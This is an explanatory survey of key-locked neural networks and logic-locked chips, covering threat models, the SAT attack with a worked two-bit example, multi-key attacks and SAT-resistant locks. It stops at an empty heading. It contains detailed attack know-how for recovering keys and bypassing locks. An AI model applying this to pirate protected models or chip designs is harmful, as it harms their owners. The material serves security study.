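# Key-locked neural networks and the attacks that unlock them

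## What a key-locked network is and who attacks it

A key-locked neural network is one whose owner has altered its weights or computation so that it performs well only with a secret key. The owner can put the altered weights on a public server or ship them inside a product, and give the key only to paying customers, usually inside a chip. Anyone else who obtains the file can run it but will get bad answers. The idea comes from logic locking, in which chip designers add key inputs to a circuit so that it computes the intended function only with the right key. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) applied the idea to neural networks with HPNN (Hardware Protected Neural Network), the first widely cited lock of this kind. They reported accuracy drops of 73.22 to 80.17% for unauthorised use of their published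 models.

Owners lock their networks because a trained network is expensive to make and easy to copy. Training takes data, computing time and skill, but the result can be copied as a single file. Li, Zhao and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Design Automation Conference, 2024) that anyone who has a model's true parameters can also use them to build inputs that fool it or to reconstruct sensitive examples from its training data.

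### Weights, neurons and the ReLU

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, and the unit that produces one entry of the new list is a neuron. A neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, its bias. The result is its pre-activation value. In symbols, neuron $j$ of layer $i$ computes

$$z_{i,j} = A^{(i)}_j x_{i-1} + b^{(i)}_j$$

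where $x_{i-1}$ is the list from the layer before, $A^{(i)}_j$ is the neuron's row of weights and $b^{(i)}_j$ is its bias. The neuron then applies an activation function to $z$. The default choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(z, 0)$, which passes a positive value through unchanged and turns everything else into zero. A neuron is active when $z$ is positive and inactive otherwise, and it sits at its critical point when $z$ is exactly zero. The last layer has no ReLU. Its raw numbers, the logits, are scores for the possible answers.

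In one kind of lock, a bit of a secret key controls whether the hardware flips the sign of a neuron's pre-activation value. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 receives the inputs 3 and 1. Its pre-activation value is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which the ReLU passes on unchanged. If an attacker has the key bit wrong, the value becomes −4, the ReLU turns it into 0, and every later layer computes from the wrong number. Other locks shuffle the outputs of neurons, swap columns of weights, or scramble each stored weight separately. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) has perhaps the simplest lock. The owner overwrites some of the weights in the locked copy, and the key is a short list of their positions and true values.

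### Why not just encrypt the file, or watermark it?

Encryption protects a network's file on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary processor needs the plain weights to run the network. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, criticize software product keys because the program checks the key only once, after which the unlocked model sits in memory, where a thief can copy it. Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, note that ResNet50, a modest-sized image network, takes up about 98 MB, while the memory on a processor chip typically runs to tens of megabytes. Weights that don't fit are stored in separate memory chips, which an attacker with physical access can probe. A key lock is supposed to avoid this by making the key part of the computation, so that the network needs it on every query.

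This argument is mainly about overhead, since a chip can keep its outside memory encrypted and decrypt the weights as they arrive. Goldstein and colleagues sketch such a system and add their lock as an extra layer. But the decryption has to keep pace with memory that moves more than 80 gigabits a second. The most efficient hardware they cite for the standard AES cipher manages about 150 gigabits a second, but it takes up a lot of chip area. Locks add less overhead. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a lock for language models, reports less than 0.1% extra computation with a key of 7,168 bits.

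Watermarking hides a mark in a network's weights or behaviour so that the owner can later prove that a suspicious copy is theirs, but a thief can still use the copy. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models*, called this passive verification, as opposed to active authorization control, and found that most existing methods were passive. *LymphNode* (2026), which presents an access-control scheme, observes that a watermark doesn't stop people from running a leaked model and making money from it. Locks remain less common than watermarks, and *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of image-generating models, describes them as a still relatively small family by comparison.

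### The usual attacker

In *LLA*, Li and colleagues describe an attacker fairly typical of the field, who could be a customer, a cloud provider, a network operator, or several of them working together. The attacker has the architecture, all the locked weights and a small portion of the training data. They can also send inputs to a working copy, either through a cloud service or on an activated chip, and see the outputs. They cannot read the key out of the chip or run an unauthorised model on it. The key is stored in tamper-proof memory or in a trusted platform module (a dedicated security component), or the device derives it from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns small manufacturing differences into a key unique to that device.

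The working copy is called an oracle. An oracle-guided attacker has one, and can check any guess at the key by running the locked weights with that guess and comparing the outputs with the oracle's. An oracle-less attacker can't make this check. *Challenging the Security of Logic Locking Schemes* (2020) describes the oracle-less case for circuits, in which the attacker knows where the key inputs are but has no activated chip and must work out the key from minimal information.

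An attacker without an oracle has better prospects against networks, because labelled data can stand in for the oracle. Someone with a few thousand correctly labelled photographs can try a key and count the network's right answers. Goldstein and colleagues attacked their own lock this way. Without using a working copy, they flipped key bits one at a time and kept each flip that raised accuracy on a known test set.

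Schemes differ in which of these powers they assume an attacker has. Alam and Mukhopadhyay give the attacker no oracle, only a "manifest dataset" of labelled data that resembles the training set. In Li and colleagues' 2024 attack on HPNN, the attacker needs no training data but can query an oracle with arbitrary inputs. HPNN's designers had allowed the attacker more than this, so a successful attack is stronger evidence against the scheme.

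Papers also differ in where they assume the key is kept. *RBNN* (2021), a lock for small connected devices, does not rely on secure key storage, on the grounds that cheap and mid-range phones are unlikely to have it. It derives the key from a PUF in the device's ordinary memory cells instead. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) uses a small patch as the key, rather than a secret held in hardware. The user inserts the patch into any image to unlock the network, so an attacker who sees one authorised image may well have seen the key.

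Unlike most others, Goldstein and colleagues also require that the thief not notice the lock. They try to lower accuracy while keeping the overall mix of answers looking normal. This helps only against a thief who has no correct labels to check the answers against and has not heard of the scheme.

### What counts as winning

An attacker who recovers the key gets the exact original network and can run it or give it away. But the attacker may not need the exact original. A fine-tuning attack ignores the key and continues training the locked weights on the attacker's own data until accuracy returns, producing a different network that does the same task.

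An attacker can also find the locking part and cut it out or bypass it, which is called a removal attack. Li and colleagues consider locks vulnerable to removal if they only disguise a network's inputs, outputs or convolution filters (the small blocks of weights that image networks slide across a picture), because the key bits have no connection with what the network learned. HPNN's lock is harder to remove because the owner trains the weights with the sign flips in place, and the weights no longer work together without them. Another kind of removal replaces the whole locked portion. *LLA* concedes that an attacker with enough computing power might do this by distillation, which means training a new component to imitate the old one.

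These goals call for different measurements. The simplest is wrong-key accuracy, the locked network's accuracy under an incorrect key. Researchers usually average it over random keys, such as 16 in the 2024 attack on HPNN and 100 in *Deep-Lock*. It varies greatly with the number of key bits. LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, scored 99.0% before locking. Under wrong keys, it scored 16.4% with a 128-bit HPNN lock and 86.7% with a 32-bit one. A pirate who needs only modest accuracy could therefore use the network with the 32-bit lock without finding the key.

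*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) separates hard locks, which prevent use on the wrong hardware, from soft locks, which degrade it, and describes HPNN as similar to a hard lock. But a network with the wrong HPNN key still produces answers, so how hard the lock is depends on their measured accuracy. Average accuracy across wrong keys can also make a lock look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one key that works well. When Li and colleagues drew 100 random keys for a weakened version of *LLA*, some left the model performing relatively well.

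Fidelity is the share of the secret that an attack recovers. For sign-flip locks, it is the percentage of key bits recovered correctly. For locks that permute neurons, it is the percentage of protected neurons returned to their original places. Random guessing gets about half of the key bits right, so 55% fidelity on a sign-flip lock is barely better than chance, whereas randomly shuffling neurons within groups of 16 returns only about one in 16 to its original place.

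Fidelity does not reliably predict accuracy. In one of the 2024 experiments, an attack recovered 60 of 64 key bits on a small digit-reading network but reached only 78.6% accuracy, against 98.1% for the original. On LeNet, recovering 62 of 64 bits gave 98.9% accuracy. A pirate cares about accuracy, but an attacker who wants to build inputs that fool the owner's deployed system also needs fidelity. Researchers also report how long an attack takes and how many queries it sends to the oracle.

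### The from-scratch baseline

Fine-tuning attacks need one more comparison, and papers often leave it out. An attacker who owns some labelled data could always throw the stolen weights away and train a fresh network on that data. Whatever accuracy the fresh network reaches is the from-scratch baseline. If fine-tuning the locked weights does no better, the theft gained the attacker nothing, however impressive the number looks. The lock has leaked value only to the extent that the fine-tuned network beats the fresh one, given the same data and the same care in training. (For an attacker with no data the baseline is random guessing, which is why wrong-key accuracy well above chance is already a leak.)

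*Deep-Lock* shows how much the omission matters. Alam and Mukhopadhyay gave their attacker 10% of the training data. They cite earlier results in which an attacker with the same share fine-tuned an HPNN-locked model to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 78.53% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They read this as a weakness of HPNN. They may be right, but they give no figure for a new network trained on the same 10%. The locked weights helped the attacker only if that network is less accurate than the fine-tuned one. If it reached 70% on Fashion-MNIST, for example, the locked weights added about 12 percentage points.

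*Deep-Lock* reports that its own lock kept accuracy at the level of random guessing throughout the fine-tuning. Sensible training from scratch on that much data should beat random guessing, so the locked weights were a worse starting point than fresh ones, at least with the training recipe tested. This is a good result for the lock, but it also means that the best accuracy this attacker could expect is that of training from scratch, which *Deep-Lock* does not report.

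Other authors compare the computation required instead. Li and colleagues report that HPNN's designers found that fine-tuning from a random wrong key takes more computation than training from scratch, and *LLA* claims that training under a wrong key can also take more. Computation is not a sufficient measure, however, because an attacker who is short of data cannot make up for it with computing time. For that attacker, the relevant measure is how much accuracy the stolen weights add at a fixed amount of data.

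### The other "model locking"

"Model locking" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first in a search. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, use it for published weights that work normally for everyone without a key but resist fine-tuning. They credit the term to Rosati and colleagues in 2025. The aim is to let people run an open model while making it harder to adapt, for instance to remove its usage restrictions.

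Their method exploits a difference in memory use between running a network and training it. A computer running a network makes one pass through the layers and can discard intermediate results along the way, but during training it has to store those results to work out how each weight should change. So they replace certain blocks of a language model with much deeper chains of thin layers that compute nearly the same function with a similar number of parameters. The memory needed to train the model grows with the depth of the chain, while the resources needed to run it stay about the same.

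What carries over to key locks is their definition of success, which they state as a cost. Let $f$ be the original model and $g$ the locked one, and let $C_T(g \to p)$ be the cost, in hours of GPU time, of the cheapest strategy that takes $g$ to performance $p$ on task $T$. The lock works with factor $\kappa > 1$ if

$$C_T(g \to p) \geq \kappa \cdot C_T(f \to p)$$

for every task and target, provided that $g$ also stays within a small tolerance of $f$ in ordinary use. The minimum runs over everything the attacker could try, and the attacker knows how the lock works. (The second condition is Kerckhoffs's principle, the old rule in cryptography that security should not depend on hiding the method.) Failed attempts count towards the bill: if an attack needs a search for the right learning rate, the whole search goes into its cost.

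For a key-locked network, the natural comparison is with the GPU-hours needed to reach $p$ without the stolen weights, which is the from-scratch baseline again. Sakamoto and colleagues also say that any such protection must fail against an attacker with the resources to pretrain an equivalent model, or to distill one from a working model's outputs, because that attacker doesn't need to break the lock. Under their kind of lock, the attacker can get those outputs from the published model, but under a key lock they have to come from the oracle, since the locked copy gives bad answers without the key. One successful attacker may be enough to defeat the protection, because they can share the unlocked weights with everyone else.

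## XOR locks on circuits and the SAT attack

Chip designers faced the copying problem before the owners of neural networks did. Most companies that design chips have them made by an outside factory, called a foundry, which needs the complete design. *Logic Locking*, a conference tutorial (Guin and Subramanyan, 2019), lists ways a design can be misused. The foundry can copy it, or make more chips than the contract allows and sell the surplus. Buyers have little chance of telling surplus chips from legitimate ones, because both come off the same production line. A company that licenses a block of circuitry for one product can also secretly use it in others.

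A hardware watermark, like one in a neural network, doesn't stop anyone from making or selling copies. With logic locking, the foundry builds chips that don't work properly without a key. The designer, or a party the designer trusts, loads the key into tamper-proof memory on each chip after manufacture and before sale.

### EPIC and the XOR gate

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov introduced this kind of lock in 2008 with EPIC ("Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits"). It uses XOR and XNOR logic gates. An XOR ("exclusive or") gate takes two bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, while an XNOR gate outputs 1 when the two bits agree.

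To lock a circuit, the designer cuts a wire and puts one of these gates in the gap. One input of the gate is the signal that the wire used to carry, and the other is a key bit. If the signal is $x$, then

$$x \oplus 0 = x, \qquad x \oplus 1 = \text{NOT } x$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. An XOR gate therefore passes the signal through when the key bit is 0 and inverts it when the key bit is 1, while an XNOR gate does the reverse. The designer repeats this on many wires, with a key bit for each. A chip with a wrong key still runs, but some of its internal signals are upside down and everything downstream computes from them. The sign-flip locks on neural networks use the same trick on numbers.

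Guin and Subramanyan show why the choice of gate matters with a deliberately bad scheme that uses AND and OR gates instead of XOR and XNOR. An AND gate passes a signal only if its other input is 1. If that input is 0, the output is always 0 and the wire is useless. So anyone who sees an AND gate attached to a key input knows that the key bit is 1, and by the same reasoning an OR gate means 0. An attacker can read the whole key from the layout without a working chip. XOR and XNOR gates don't reveal the key this way, because they pass the signal either unchanged or inverted, and both are plausible in a working circuit. The designer still has to avoid always pairing XOR with 0 and XNOR with 1. One way is to let some key gates invert the signal under the correct key and add an inverter to cancel the inversion. The design software then merges the added inverter into the surrounding gates.

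All chips built from one layout need the same key to the gates, so EPIC adds ordinary cryptography. Each chip generates its own pair of cryptographic keys from random physical variation, and the designer encrypts the common key separately for each chip. The foundry has to contact the designer to activate each chip, which lets the designer count the chips. But the encryption protects the common key only during delivery, so it doesn't stop an attacker who can work out that key from the circuit's behaviour.

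A lock would be safer if it were a proper cipher. *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, which announces the SAT attack described below, explains that something like AES would take up a significant part of a chip's area and timing budget, more than designers can spare. Designers instead proposed a variety of simpler schemes, many of which insert a few kinds of gate at carefully chosen places.

An attack from 2012 had already shown that the placement of key gates matters. Chip makers use automatic test software to find inputs that reveal manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck permanently at 1. Rajendran and colleagues noticed that an unknown key bit resembles such a fault. In Guin and Subramanyan's account of the attack, the software finds an input for which the output depends on one chosen key bit. The attacker applies the input to a working chip, reads the bit from the output, and moves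 on to the next. Rajendran and colleagues also proposed placing key gates so that the gates interfere with each other and no single input exposes one bit while its neighbour is unknown. This stops an attacker who works bit by bit, but not one who reasons about the whole key at once.

### Boolean satisfiability

A Boolean formula combines variables that can each be 0 or 1 using AND, OR and NOT. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to find values for the variables that make the formula true, or to prove that there are none. For example,

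$$(a \vee b) \wedge (\neg a \vee \neg b \vee c)$$

is true when $a$ or $b$ is 1 and, in addition, at least one of "not $a$", "not $b$" and $c$ holds. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ satisfies it whatever $c$ is.

With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ combinations to try, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other hard problems. Practical formulas are often much easier than the worst case. Guin and Subramanyan note that modern solvers regularly handle formulas with millions of variables and constraints, and that chip companies routinely use them to check that two versions of a circuit do the same thing.

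To use a solver on a circuit, the attacker first has to turn the circuit into a formula. The standard method gives each gate's output its own variable and adds a few short clauses to describe the gate. For an OR gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $d$, the clauses are

$$(a \vee b \vee \neg d) \wedge (\neg a \vee d) \wedge (\neg b \vee d)$$

The first clause rules out an output of 1 when both inputs are 0. The other two rule out an output of 0 when either input is 1. Joining the clauses for all the gates gives a formula for the whole circuit, and its length grows in proportion to the number of gates. This formula, written $C(X, K, Y)$, is true when the locked circuit, given the inputs $X$ and the key $K$, produces the outputs $Y$.

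### The attack step by step

An attacker can feed random inputs to a working chip, record the outputs, and have a solver find a key that fits them all. Many inputs rule out no keys, because they produce the same output under every key. The attacker also can't tell when to stop, because two keys that agree on every input tried so far may differ on the next one.

The SAT attack in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) solved both problems by having the solver choose the inputs as well.

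1. The attacker writes down two copies of the locked circuit. The copies share the same inputs $X$ but have separate keys, $K_1$ and $K_2$. The attacker then requires their outputs to differ:

$$C(X, K_1, Y_1) \wedge C(X, K_2, Y_2) \wedge (Y_1 \neq Y_2)$$

2. The solver looks for values that satisfy this formula. If it succeeds, it returns an input $\hat{X}$ and two keys that disagree about the output. This $\hat{X}$ is a distinguishing input.

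3. The attacker applies $\hat{X}$ to the oracle, which is an activated chip, and records the true output $\hat{Y}$.

4. The attacker adds the constraints $C(\hat{X}, K_1, \hat{Y})$ and $C(\hat{X}, K_2, \hat{Y})$ to the formula. From now on, both keys have to reproduce the answer that the real chip gave.

5. The attacker goes back to step 2. When the solver proves that no distinguishing input remains, the attacker drops the requirement that the outputs differ, and the solver returns any key that fits all the recorded answers.

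Step 2 finds two keys only to choose a useful input to query. The keys give different outputs on $\hat{X}$, so at most one of them can match the chip, and the query rules out at least one key. It usually rules out many more, because the new constraint excludes every key that gives the wrong output on $\hat{X}$. The number of keys is finite and each round removes at least one, so the attack must end.

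The key returned at the end is guaranteed to work. The correct key $K^*$ survives every round because it always gives the same output as the chip. Suppose another key $K$ also survives to the end but computes a different function. Then $K$ and $K^*$ give different outputs on some input. That input, together with the two keys, would satisfy the formula in step 2, so the solver could not have proved that there were no distinguishing inputs left. Every surviving key therefore gives the correct output on every input, including those the attacker never tried.

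The surviving key may differ from the one the designer chose. If two XOR key gates sit one after the other on the same wire, the keys 00 and 11 both leave the signal unchanged. A pirate cannot tell them apart from the circuit's inputs and outputs, but either one unlocks the circuit. By the measures used for neural networks, an attack that recovers a different key from the designer's could have imperfect fidelity and still give perfect accuracy.

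### A two-bit example

Take a small circuit that computes $(a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } c$, and lock it with two XOR gates:

$$y = (((a \text{ AND } b) \oplus k_1) \text{ OR } c) \oplus k_2$$

The correct key is $k_1k_2 = 00$. There are four possible keys and eight possible inputs. Suppose that the solver first returns the input $a,b,c = 1,1,0$, and later $0,0,1$. The outputs under each key are:

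| Key $k_1k_2$ | Output on 1,1,0 | Output on 0,0,1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

The working chip returns 1 on the first input. This rules out 01 and 10 and leaves 00 and 11. The solver then looks for an input on which 00 and 11 give different outputs, and finds 0,0,1. The chip returns 1 again, which rules out 11. Only 00 is left, so both copies of the circuit must have the same key and their outputs can't differ. The solver finds no more distinguishing inputs, and the attack ends after two queries.

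The second input must have $c = 1$. When $c$ is 0, the formula simplifies to $y = (a \text{ AND } b) \oplus k_1 \oplus k_2$, so the output depends only on whether the two key bits are equal. An attacker who picked inputs at random might try all four with $c = 0$ and still be unable to choose between the keys 00 and 11, whereas the solver immediately picks an input that distinguishes them.

### How well it worked

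Subramanyan and colleagues tested the attack on six published locking schemes and found them all vulnerable. They recovered a working key for 418 of the 441 locked circuits, or 95%. They also presented a "partial-break" algorithm, which can reveal some key bits when the full attack doesn't finish.

Adding more key gates did not stop the attack. According to the paper's announcement, it worked even in "ridiculous scenarios", such as when the lock increased the chip's area by 50%. It also worked against the interfering placement that Rajendran and colleagues had proposed in 2012. According to Guin and Subramanyan, the attack broke every method known at the time for locking combinational circuits, which have no memory.

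SAT attacks can also reveal a key in seconds, according to Hu, Beerel and Nuzzo, though they caution that researchers typically test both attacks and defences on small benchmark circuits. Times on small circuits are weak evidence of how long the attack would take on a full-sized processor. The 95% success rate is better evidence of the attack's strength, since it covers many circuits and six ways of placing the gates.

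A small number of queries is enough to find a 100-bit key, even though it has about $10^{30}$ possible values. Zhong and Guin (2022) explain this by looking at the clauses that build up inside the solver. Each answer from the chip adds new relations between key bits, such as "these two bits are equal" in the example above, and one such relation can eliminate half of the remaining keys. Zhong and Guin find that the number of queries grows linearly with the length of the key. This fits ordinary XOR locks well, but some locks force the number to grow exponentially.

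### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the locked netlist, the complete list of gates and the wires between them. A foundry can reconstruct it from the files and masks it uses to make the chip. The attacker must also tell the key inputs from the ordinary ones, which is usually easy because the key inputs connect to the tamper-proof memory.

The oracle is only slightly harder to get. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) describes a foundry that obtains an earlier copy of the chip, already activated by the designer, on the open market. El Massad and colleagues demonstrated the same threat as Subramanyan and colleagues. A designer who sells activated chips to the public can hardly stop an attacker from getting one. Chips that go only to a few trusted customers are harder to obtain, unless one goes missing.

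The last requirement is access to the chip's internal state. The attack as described applies to a circuit whose output depends only on its present input, but real chips also have flip-flops, memory cells that carry values from one clock cycle to the next. If the attacker can set and read the flip-flops, they can treat the logic between them as a circuit without memory, and the attack works. Most chips allow this through a scan chain, a test feature that links the flip-flops in a line so that a tester can shift values in and out.

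Designers can't omit the scan chain, because the foundry needs it to test chips for manufacturing faults before activation. Guin and Subramanyan describe a design that keeps the scan chain for these tests but blocks its output once the key is in place. During testing, special cells hold the key inputs at values other than the real key, so the foundry never needs that key. On six benchmark circuits with 128-bit keys, the design increased circuit area by between 0.80% (for the largest circuit) and 7.84%.

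Blocking the scan chain makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Later versions of the attack look for a sequence of inputs, rather than a single input, that distinguishes two keys over several clock cycles. The attacker copies the circuit once per cycle and joins the copies end to end, so the formula grows with the length of the sequence.

### Where the solver slows down

The attack can become expensive either because it needs too many queries or because each call to the solver takes too long.

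Guin and Subramanyan report that the most resistant circuit in the 2015 experiments with the SAT attack was c2670, a fairly small circuit that outlasted both the multipliers and a circuit for the DES cipher. It was hard to unlock because it contains a large AND tree, a group of gates that outputs 1 only when all of its inputs are 1. With an XOR key gate on each of the tree's $N$ inputs, each key makes the tree output 1 on exactly one input pattern. A query that returns 0 rules out only the key that would have given 1 on that input. The attacker needs $2^N/2$ queries on average, which is more than 500,000 for a tree with 20 inputs. Lock designers soon began to add such structures on purpose, although a circuit locked this way hardly ever gives a wrong output, even with the wrong key.

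The usual concern with multipliers is that solver calls will be slow. Each output bit can depend on many input bits through long chains of additions, so a solver may have to work through a huge number of cases to prove that two copies of the circuit always agree, which the final step of the attack requires. The formula also gets longer with every query, because each recorded answer adds two more constrained copies of the circuit. *An Efficient SAT-Attack Algorithm Against Logic Encryption* attributes some very long running times to this build-up of clauses and reports a much faster version that accounts for equivalent clauses.

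Roshanisefat, Thirumala and colleagues (2018) compared six solvers for the SAT attack and found that the best choice depended on the size of the problem. On extremely large circuits with very difficult locks, the attack could run out of memory before it ran out of time, and Lingeling, which used the least memory, did best. Some later locks, such as Full-Lock and InterLock, insert blocks that are hard for SAT solvers in order to make the attack infeasible, according to McDaniel, Zuzak and Srivastava.

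These limits come from running times for particular solvers and versions of the attack, so they are weaker evidence of security than they appear. A circuit that takes a solver two days isn't secure if someone finds a way to divide up the work.

### The multi-key attack

Hu, Cherupalli and colleagues (2024) at Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, found such a way in *Late Breaking Results*. Their attack looks for several keys, each correct for only some inputs, instead of one key that is correct for all of them. A switch then selects the right key for each input.

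The two-bit circuit above is an example. Its inputs can be split into those with $c = 0$ and those with $c = 1$. When $c$ is 0, the key 11 always gives the correct output, because the two inversions cancel. When $c$ is 1, the correct output is always 1, and the key 10 produces it. Both keys are wrong for the whole circuit, but a circuit that applies 11 when $c$ is 0 and 10 when $c$ is 1 computes the original function exactly. Each half of the search is also easier than the whole, since a single query is enough to find a key that works for that half.

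In general, the attacker picks $N$ input wires and fixes them to each of their $2^N$ possible patterns. Hu and colleagues choose the wires that feed the most key-controlled gates, so that fixing them simplifies the circuit as much as possible. For each pattern, design software removes the logic that is no longer needed, and the ordinary SAT attack runs on what remains. These $2^N$ attacks are independent, so they can run at the same time on separate processor cores. The attacker then joins the resulting keys with a multiplexer, a switch controlled by the chosen input wires.

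They first tried this on SARLock, a lock designed so that each query rules out only one wrong key. With a 12-bit key, the ordinary attack needed 4,095 queries. When they split the problem into 16 parts, each part needed 255 queries. The total is almost unchanged, at 4,080, so the gain here comes entirely from running the parts in parallel. An attacker with 16 cores removes about four bits' worth of protection, which the designer can restore by adding four bits to the key.

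The second test, which had more striking results, used a lock that replaced part of the circuit with look-up tables. These are small memories that can act as any gate, and their contents formed the 156-bit key. Hu and colleagues attacked eight benchmark circuits on a server with 16 cores. The table shows five of these circuits, including the multiplier c6288. The last column gives the total work, which is the mean time per part multiplied by 16.

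| Circuit | Ordinary SAT attack | Slowest of the 16 parts | All 16 parts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3540 | 158,416 s | 560 s | 5,024 s |
| c880 | 42,312 s | 170 s | 2,034 s |
| c6288 | 8,653 s | 213 s | 1,637 s |
| c2670 | 91,403 s | 57,304 s | 609,661 s |
| c5315 | 1,775 s | 5,627 s | 37,742 s |

The reported reduction in running time of up to 99.6% comes from comparing the slowest part with the ordinary attack. On c3540, the time fell from 44 hours to under 10 minutes. Splitting a job 16 ways could by itself account for a reduction of about 94%, but the reduction was larger on six of the eight circuits, so the attack would be faster on those even with a single core. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra reduction to the smaller formulas and to the larger number of keys that work for each part.

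The method doesn't always help. On c2670, the slowest part took 63% as long as the ordinary attack, and the total work went up almost sevenfold. On c5315, even the parallel attack took three times as long as the ordinary one. An attacker can't be sure in advance whether splitting will help, but could run both attacks at once and stop when either finishes. The ordinary attack solved the multiplier faster than it solved six of the other seven circuits, and splitting cut the time to under four minutes.

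The multi-key attack produces several keys, which are less convenient than one because the chip needs a multiplexer to switch between them. A foundry's surplus locked chips have no such multiplexer, so the foundry would have to change the design and manufacture new chips. This is an obstacle to selling overproduced chips but not to copying the design, since a pirate who has the netlist and plans to make a new chip can add a multiplexer at little cost.

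### Beyond locked chips

The SAT attack can also recover unknown bits that aren't a key in the usual sense. *Function Recovery Attacks in Gate-Hiding Garbled Circuits using SAT Solving* (2026) applies it to a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute something together while keeping both their data and the function private. In the version under attack, the circuit's wiring is visible but the type of each gate is hidden, and the attacker uses the solver to recover the gate types. The paper concludes that the visible wiring alone can be enough to recover the function in practice, and reports an optimised attack up to 159 times faster than the baseline with no additional queries.

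The SAT attack doesn't carry over directly to a ReLU network, because the locked neurons compute with real-valued numbers, and a formula encoding that arithmetic bit by bit would be enormous.

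## SAT-resistant locks and neural accelerator chips

A neural network's arithmetic is difficult for a SAT solver to handle, but the chip that runs the network is an ordinary digital circuit. Its designer has the usual reasons to lock it, and the SAT attack works on it as it does on any other chip. After 2015, many lock designers tried to stop the attack by making it need more queries. In *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021) explain that the alternative, slowing down each solver call, usually takes too much area for most chips.

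### One wrong answer per key

SARLock and Anti-SAT are the best-known locks of this kind. Each adds a block of gates whose output is almost always 0, and XORs that output with a wire in the original circuit, so the wire's signal flips only when the block outputs 1.

SARLock's block outputs 1 only when the circuit's input equals the key in use. An extra check keeps the output at 0 if that key is correct. The table shows a three-bit version whose correct key is 101. A cross marks a wrong output.

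| Input | Key 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | ✗ | | | | | | | |
| 001 | | ✗ | | | | | | |
| 010 | | | ✗ | | | | | |
| 011 | | | | ✗ | | | | |
| 100 | | | | | ✗ | | | |
| 101 | | | | | | | | |
| 110 | | | | | | | ✗ | |
| 111 | | | | | | | | ✗ |

Each wrong key fails on one input, and each input exposes at most one wrong key. If the attacker queries 010, the chip's answer rules out the key 010 and leaves all the others. The solver never picks 101, because every key gives the same output on that input. The attacker therefore needs seven queries, one for each wrong key. In the earlier XOR example, each query removed half of the remaining keys. With $k$ key bits, this lock takes $2^k - 1$ queries, which is why the 12-bit SARLock in the multi-key experiments took 4,095. A 64-bit key would take about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

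Anti-SAT gets a similar result from two blocks that compute opposite functions. Let $g$ be an AND tree over $n$ input bits, like the one that made c2670 hard to unlock, and let $\bar{g}$ be its opposite. The key has two halves, $K_1$ and $K_2$, and the added block outputs

$$Y = g(X \oplus K_1) \wedge \bar{g}(X \oplus K_2)$$

If the halves are equal, $g$ and $\bar{g}$ always disagree, so $Y$ is always 0 and the circuit works. If they differ, $Y$ is 1 on exactly one input, the one that $K_1$ turns into all ones. Zhou and Zhang (2019) note in *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* that the number of queries then grows exponentially with the number of input bits.

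### A wrong key that nearly works

The drawback of this protection is that a wrong key rarely causes errors. If the added block has 32 input bits, a wrong key produces a wrong output for about one in 4.3 billion inputs, so a pirate could enter a random key and sell the chip.

Designers can combine the SARLock block with an ordinary XOR lock, so that a random key causes noticeable errors. But approximate versions of the SAT attack, such as AppSAT and Double DIP, can defeat the XOR lock. AppSAT stops early and returns a key that works on nearly all inputs. Double DIP looks for inputs that rule out at least two wrong keys at once, which avoids wasting queries on keys that differ only in their SARLock bits. Both attacks give the attacker working XOR bits. The SARLock bits may still be wrong, but that affects very few inputs.

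A pirate who wants no errors can use a bypass attack. The pirate picks a wrong key, finds the few inputs that give wrong outputs with that key, and adds a small circuit that corrects those outputs.

### Cutting the block out

The added block is also easy to find, because an AND of 32 bits is almost never 1 and few wires in a useful circuit are so skewed. An attack based on signal probability skew estimates how often each wire carries a 1 and uses the most extreme cases to locate the lock's output. The attacker then replaces that output with a constant 0. Liu and colleagues consider Anti-SAT especially vulnerable to this attack because removing the block leaves the original circuit intact.

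Anti-SAT's exponential query count applies to an attacker who searches the whole key at once. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (2022) shows that an attacker who can tell which key bits feed $g$ and which feed $\bar{g}$ can find a working key with a single query. The attacker fixes $K_1$ at any value, which leaves one input on which $g$ outputs 1. To avoid an error on that input, $\bar{g}$ has to output 0, and only one value of $K_2$ makes it do so. Fixing $K_2$ instead doesn't help, since each query then rules out only one value of $K_1$.

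Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) makes removing the locking circuitry less useful to an attacker. The designer changes the original circuit so that it gives wrong outputs on some protected inputs, and adds a restore unit that corrects them when it has the right key. An attacker who cuts out the restore unit is left with a faulty circuit. In SFLL-flex, one version of the scheme, the designer chooses $c$ protected patterns of $k$ bits each, and a wrong key fails on a share $c/2^k$ of all inputs. When $c$ is a power of two, the SAT attack's chance of success within $q$ queries is $qc/2^k$. Doubling the number of protected patterns therefore doubles both the share of inputs on which a wrong key fails and the attack's chance of success.

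### How many queries a damaging lock can withstand

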